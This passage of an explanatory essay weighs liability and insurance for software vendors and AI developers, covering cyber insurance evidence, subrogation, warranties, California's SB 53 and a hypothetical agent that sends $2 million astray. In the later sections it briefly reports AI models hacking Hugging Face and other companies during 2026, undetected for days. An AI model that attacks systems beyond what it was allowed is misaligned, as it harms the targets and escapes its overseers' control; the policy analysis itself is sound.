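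That is plausible, but the figures can't establish it. A quarter of 20 groups is only five, and ranking insurers by results would produce a gap even if much of it were luck. An insurer can also improve its loss ratio by turning away risky firms, which doesn't protect those firms. A better test would follow similar companies before and after an insurer imposed a requirement. The paper acknowledges that scholars are generally skeptical that insurers can improve security, partly because insurance can encourage crime.

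Insurers also know more about software than they used to. In *Software Liability and Insurance*, Daniel Woods (2024) says that they have linked some products to a higher risk of claims and priced their policies accordingly. Schwarcz and Wolff's description of pricing by revenue and sector is therefore too simple for at least part of the market. Woods lectures at the University of Edinburgh and also works for Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, so he has both inside knowledge of the market and a stake in it.

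### Would vendors respond differently?

Nearly all of this history concerns companies that criminals hacked, while the 2023 proposal targeted the companies that wrote the software. Since a vendor can fix a flaw once for all its customers, security spending by vendors might prevent far more harm than the same spending by their customers.

Insurers might also find vendors easier to judge in some respects. An insurer covering 2,000 hospitals and shops has to assess 2,000 networks, each with its own equipment and mistakes. If those organizations all use the same program, an insurer covering the vendor could pay for one thorough review of the code. It could also recognize a hard-coded password as a risk without years of claims data. This favors Dempsey's list of banned flaws over a vague duty to be reasonable, because an insurer could check for the flaws before setting the premium.

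In other respects, vendors would be harder to insure. One flaw could hit all 2,000 customers, and an insurer could not spread that risk. Woods warns that harsh liability could lead insurers to raise prices steeply or withdraw, as they did when they excluded pollution from general liability policies. Vendors' lawyers might also discourage programmers from writing down known flaws. A safe harbor would partly counteract this, since a vendor would need records to prove it qualified.

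Many vendors already buy technology errors and omissions insurance, which covers claims over mistakes in their products and services. Woods is unsure whether these insurers would make vendors write better software, and he calls for studies of how this insurance affects vendors' practices. The cyber insurance record is a good reason not to assume that insurers would improve software. It is weaker evidence that vendor liability would fail, because vendors have faced too little liability for anyone to have observed how they or their insurers would respond.

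### Letting insurers recover costs from vendors

Woods proposes using hacked companies' insurers to put pressure on vendors. If an insurer pays a hospital's claim after an attack, it could sue the vendor whose careless work let the attackers in. Lawyers call this subrogation. The hospital would get its money quickly, and the vendor could still end up paying.

Insurers rarely sue software vendors today because software contracts often waive their right to sue or cap the damages. One insurer sued Accellion, a maker of file-transfer software, over a customer's $2 million ransom and $375,000 in other costs. Accellion replied that the contract limited its liability to the fees the customer had paid, about $42,000. The two sides settled, and neither paid the other.

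A vendor liability law could void such waivers. Woods would also have courts ignore insurance payments when they set damages, so that a vendor doesn't owe less because its customers bought insurance. If an award doesn't cover the whole loss, the insurer and its customer must divide it. Suppose a hospital loses $1 million, its insurer pays $700,000, and a court orders the vendor to pay $500,000. Under the usual rule, the hospital would first receive the $300,000 that insurance didn't cover, and the insurer would get the remaining $200,000. Woods leans toward paying the insurer first, which would give it the entire $500,000 and a stronger reason to sue.

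That would be hard on the hospital. Woods argues that most victims of insecure software are businesses with financial losses rather than injured people, and that under current law they recover nothing from vendors anyway. The argument is reasonable if the law's main purpose is deterrence, but a legislator who cared more about compensation would probably keep the usual rule.

Insurers could also bring evidence that individual victims lack. An insurer can compare policyholders who used a vendor's product with those who did not, whereas everyone in a class action against the vendor used it. Suppose 3 percent of firms using a product have a claim each year, against 1 percent of other firms. One could argue that the product caused two-thirds of its users' claims and that the vendor should pay that share. Woods calls this naive, because firms that choose the product may also be careless in other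 ways. The comparison would still be useful alongside evidence that the vendor had fallen below the standard of care.

Under this plan, an insurer needs to know how the attackers got in before it can blame a vendor, but the hacked company's lawyers may have made sure that there is no written account. The vendor's own insurer may also end up paying the damages, which again raises the question of whether that insurer would reward better programming.

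### Vendors that accepted liability voluntarily

Some security companies have promised to pay customers if their products fail. Woods (2023), in *Lemons and Liability*, identified 14 of these cyber warranties. WhiteHat Security offered the first in 2014, with a refund and up to $250,000 toward the cost of a breach. Later warranties offered up to $5 million. A warranty costs more to offer if the product often fails, so a vendor with a good product can use one to distinguish itself.

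To test this, Woods compared about 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect individual devices. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of five, and the others averaged 4.46. The difference is statistically significant, but only five products had warranties, and customers also rate things like service. The result suggests that better-liked vendors offer warranties, but it doesn't suggest that offering one makes a vendor improve its product.

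The warranties weaken the claim that any liability would ruin software companies, but these vendors chose the terms themselves, and the terms are narrow. One backup company covers ransoms that criminals demand for unlocking data but not ransoms for keeping stolen data private, because backups can't prevent a leak. Many warranties also require customers to install and maintain the product in a particular way.

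Woods found no security warranties for ordinary software, such as the hospital's billing program. He concludes that voluntary warranties are unlikely to shift much responsibility to vendors, although he thinks governments could encourage them, for example by considering them when buying software.

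## Deciding who should bear liability for AI products

In an academic paper and two 2025 posts based on it, Schwarcz and Wolff use the history of cyber insurance to argue that making AI companies liable for harm would do little to make many AI systems safer. The companies would buy insurance against the lawsuits, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have at least as much trouble rewarding careful AI companies as they had rewarding good computer security.

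The argument applies to both developers, which build AI models, and deployers, which use them in products or services. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that only ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before harm occurs, is likely to significantly change how either group tests and protects its systems.

### Which AI risks insurers could manage

How well insurance works for an AI risk depends on whether insurers hear about incidents, whether there are enough similar incidents to measure the risk, whether anyone knows which precautions work, and whether one failure could hit many customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore don't claim that insurance fails for every AI risk.

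Self-driving cars do well on most of this. On the 2026 podcast, Wolff said that nearly every crash produces an insurance claim and that everyone knows when software was driving. With enough claims, an insurer might find that crashes were more common at night or on roads with faded lane markings. It could then require carmakers to test for the problem before it covered their cars. Drivers have to carry insurance, so few people would buy a car that no insurer would cover.

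Courts can also assign blame for crashes under existing law. In 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded the victims more than $240 million, as Wolff notes in Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026).

Even self-driving cars could produce many claims at once. Wolff worries that someone might remotely take control of a large number of them and crash them deliberately. An insurer would learn very little about that risk from years of data on ordinary crashes.

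Disinformation is much harder to insure against. Nobody can say how many people a false story misled or how much it harmed them, and readers often can't tell whether AI wrote it. There is also no obvious test for it comparable to checking whether a car detects cyclists in the dark.

A victim of AI-written malware knows about the attack and can add up the cost, but Schwarcz and Wolff point out that neither the victim nor its insurer may ever learn that AI wrote the code. In that case, the insurer can't work out how much AI adds to the risk or which AI safeguards would have helped.

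Catastrophic misuse, such as terrorists using a model to make a biological weapon, does badly on every criterion except visibility. Insurers have no past claims to learn from, and one event could ruin an insurer. Experts agree on few safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Schwarcz and Wolff may overstate how little anyone knows about safeguards. They cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those had no access controls on their AI systems. They take this as evidence that AI is hard to secure, but it could equally mean that insurers should start by requiring access controls. We can't tell which without knowing what share of unbreached companies also lacked them.

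### Reports, audits and tests

Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require companies to report AI harms and to audit and test their systems. They therefore welcomed a change of direction in California. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made some AI companies liable for harm caused by their models. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and how they guard against those risks.

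Schwarcz and Wolff describe SB 53 as capping a company's penalty at $1 million, even after an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. That cap is a tenth of one percent of $1 billion, which would hardly worry a large developer. They like the law because it produces information that governments and insurers could use to learn what works. The penalty is separate from damages, so the cap doesn't by itself prevent victims from suing for their losses.

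They concede that regulators would face many of the same difficulties as insurers in choosing safeguards and dealing with catastrophic risks. This weakens the case for required tests more than the case for required reports. A regulator that doesn't know which tests work may impose useless ones, but a report is useful even if nobody yet knows how to prevent the next incident.

Audits also raise the problem of who chooses the auditor. A 2026 Connecticut law sets up a pilot program in which the state can approve up to five outside organizations to certify AI companies. Certification will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay these organizations, which would give the organizations a reason to be lenient.

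Wolff said in April 2026, when asked how likely an AI catastrophe was, that she tended toward optimism and did not see "a lot of science" suggesting one was imminent. She still favored acting before one happened.

Three months later, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not realize it was responsible for nearly a week, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The stolen data was fairly harmless, so the incident doesn't contradict Wolff's view of catastrophe. But it exposes a gap in reporting requirements, because a developer can't report something it hasn't noticed. A reporting law would probably also need to require developers to monitor their agents.

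### Who pays when an agent loses $2 million

Suppose a bookkeeping company (the deployer) builds an AI agent on another company's model and uses it to pay its customers' bills. The agent misreads an invoice and sends $2 million of one customer's money to a stranger, who withdraws it and disappears.

The customer would probably make a claim against the deployer first. Air Canada had to honor a discount that its customer service chatbot had invented, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026) find in *AI Litigation Roundup* that AI lawsuits increasingly target deployers, whereas the first wave targeted developers.

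Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, compares AI agents to dogs and wolves in Roden's *What happens if an AI agent goes rogue and causes harm?* (2026). If a Pomeranian bites someone, the victim can sue its owner, but nobody is liable for a wolf's bite. An agent paying bills on a company's instructions looks more like the Pomeranian. Courts might also treat the agent like an employee, whose employer is liable for harm done on the job. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (2024), Weil, Pistillo and colleagues consider that a plausible extension of the law. A harmed customer then wouldn't have to prove that managers at the company deploying the agent had been careless.

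The contracts could matter more than either theory. If the deployer's contract limits its liability to a year's fees, say $60,000, the customer loses $1.94 million. If the contract has no limit, the deployer owes the full $2 million and will want the developer to pay some of it. But the developer's terms probably disclaim liability, and the economic loss rule would be an obstacle to a negligence suit.

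The law firm Honigman (2026) describes a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that found that AI vendors are structured to avoid bearing such risks and that traditional insurance policies do not cover new kinds of AI liability. Testudo, a partner in the study, is an AI insurance start-up, so it benefits if companies believe they have a gap in their coverage.

The deployer's insurer might refuse to pay. A cyber policy may not cover the loss because nobody broke into a computer, and a crime policy may not because the payment began as a mistake. Technology errors and omissions insurance seems the best fit, unless the policy excludes AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. They found that insurers expressly cover some losses, exclude others, and leave the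 rest to older policies that may cover AI without mentioning it.

Wolff said in April that most insurers had not excluded AI from their general liability policies, although they had not yet paid many AI claims. *Contracts Covering Risk As Insurance Retreats from AI Exposure* (Mack, 2026) describes companies relying more on contracts to divide AI risk as insurers pull back. At the same time, indemnities, or promises to cover another company's losses, have been shrinking.

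The table shows how the $2 million might be divided if the deployer's policy has a $250,000 deductible. The developer's disclaimer holds in every row except the last.

| Terms | Customer | Deployer | Developer | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer's contract limits its liability to $60,000 | $1,940,000 | $60,000 | $0 | $0 |
| No limit, and the policy covers AI errors | $0 | $250,000 | $0 | $1,750,000 |
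| No limit, and the policy excludes AI | $0 | $2,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| No limit, the policy covers AI errors, and a new law lets a court make the developer pay half | $0 | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |

The deployer could have prevented the loss cheaply by having a person approve every payment above $10,000. It has the strongest reason to do so in the third row, where it has no insurance, and very little reason in the first. Apart from the fear of losing business, the developer has a financial reason to make the model read invoices more reliably only in the last row. If paying $2 million would bankrupt the deployer, the third row is misleading, because the customer would bear whatever the deployer couldn't pay.

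Schwarcz and Wolff include wrong transfers among the AI risks that insurers will struggle to predict. This risk looks easier than most of the others because the loss is an exact sum, the customer will certainly complain, and an insurer can check whether large payments need approval. But an insurer would struggle to estimate how often agents make such mistakes, and whether a faulty model update could cause thousands of agents to make them on the same day.

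### The case for letting lawsuits proceed

Weil and colleagues want more liability than Schwarcz and Wolff do. They recommend strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, and larger punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish a defendant. When a model fails at a task or pursues a goal its user didn't intend, they expect liability to fall mainly on its developer or provider. When a user deliberately misuses a model, the user is liable, but a user such as a terrorist group is unlikely to pay, which raises the question of whether the developer should pay instead. One of the seven authors works for an insurance company, which could gain from compulsory insurance.

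Weil and colleagues want more liability where the danger is greatest, and would possibly ease the rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars. Schwarcz and Wolff take almost the opposite position, that liability and insurance work best for self-driving cars. They focus on where insurers could help reduce the danger.

The hacking incidents of 2026 strengthened the political case for liability. Besides the Hugging Face attack, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Uren reports in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that "the best way to guarantee safety" is to make the technology's creators liable. Bessent objected that the labs were instead asking for liability shields or antitrust waivers. The headline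 of Pringle's *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (2026) quotes him as saying "We cannot absolve you of responsibility". This is clearer than the brief promise to "address liability" in the March cyber strategy.

Porcaro argues that courts should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous because it creates some risk to digital infrastructure that nobody can fully remove. Courts already apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, where accidents can happen despite every precaution. Uren describes the hacks as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. If so, ordinary negligence law should be enough, because victims could show that the developer had left out those controls.

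University of Washington law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to go that far under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Victims would then have to prove carelessness while the norms for reasonable AI safety are still developing. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing, as he thinks it did in computer security. Schwarcz and Wolff's history of cyber insurance gives some reason to doubt that comparison.

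Many scholars think strict liability is justified because nobody can see how an AI system reached its decision, so victims will usually be unable to prove negligence or a defect. The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* replies that expanding liability would make compensating injuries through insurance much more expensive. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that courts don't always need to see inside the system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. A $2 million payment to a stranger might support a similar inference.

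Lawsuits are also slow. Lawfare cites a count of 105 copyright suits against AI companies, many of them stuck in preliminary disputes such as which court should hear the case. These delays weaken the claim that courts can keep up with technology better than legislatures. If a ruling takes four years, the model will probably be obsolete before anyone learns what its developer should have done.

Congress could clarify the law. Several senators of both parties have called for makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability for their misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

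### Developers that cannot buy enough insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff's argument depends on insurers paying much of the cost of lawsuits, but the largest developers may have to pay much of it themselves. In her Tufts Now article, Wolff cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had been unable to buy as much coverage for emerging AI risks as it might need. Some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. A developer that pays its own damages gets the full benefit of preventing them, so a shortage of insurance should make liability a stronger deterrent for losses the developer can afford.

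Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement in 2025, the largest in history, shows how much a developer can afford. The company is reportedly paying part of it from its own funds, though Wolff says it is unclear how much. But the settlement is weak evidence that liability would make AI safer, because it concerned training text, which developers can't easily do without, and it left the legal question unresolved for everyone else.

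Liability gives a developer much less incentive to prevent losses it can't afford to pay for. Suppose a developer could pay at most $20 billion, and each year its models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the developer's expected bill is only $20 million. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would benefit society but lose the developer money. Strict liability wouldn't help, because the developer still couldn't pay more than $20 billion.

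Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* proposes letting courts impose punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, while the developer can still pay. In the example, the developer's expected bill falls $480 million a year short of the expected harm. If a smaller accident of the same kind had a 1 in 20 chance of happening each year, a court would have to add $9.6 billion to the award to make up the difference. The court would need to estimate the chance of a disaster that had never happened, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt insurers can make that kind of estimate. Punitive damages would also come too late if the first accident were the catastrophe.

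In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies directly to Schwarcz and Wolff. He agrees that insurance needs help from public policy, and he supports SB 53's reporting requirements. But he thinks insurers can learn about AI faster than they learned about earlier technologies, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system, which nobody can do to a nuclear plant. He also says cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on annual questionnaires.

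Trout adds that even crude premiums have some effect, since a developer that deploys its models more widely will pay more. That could slow a reckless industry, but it would slow careful developers as much as careless ones, so it doesn't answer Schwarcz and Wolff's main complaint. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, by Abraham and Sharkey (2026), doesn't answer it either. They predict that AI insurance will grow like cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion-a-year business in the United States. Schwarcz and Wolff could accept that prediction and still doubt that insurance will make AI safer.

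For catastrophes, Trout favors liability without proof of fault, along with a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that the AI companies would own together. Each member would lose money if another caused a disaster, so each would have a reason to insist on precautions. A mutual could also pay for safety research, which developers neglect because their competitors share the benefits. A strong supporter of AI liability concedes in a post published by the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone won't fix this neglect of research. If the companies refused to form a mutual, Trout would consider making catastrophe coverage compulsory.

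Trout's best precedent is nuclear power. Insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one for every 20,000 years. However, AI models change far faster than reactors did, and members of a mutual insurer would have to let it examine their most valuable models even though their rivals partly own it. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although he finished the underlying research before joining it.
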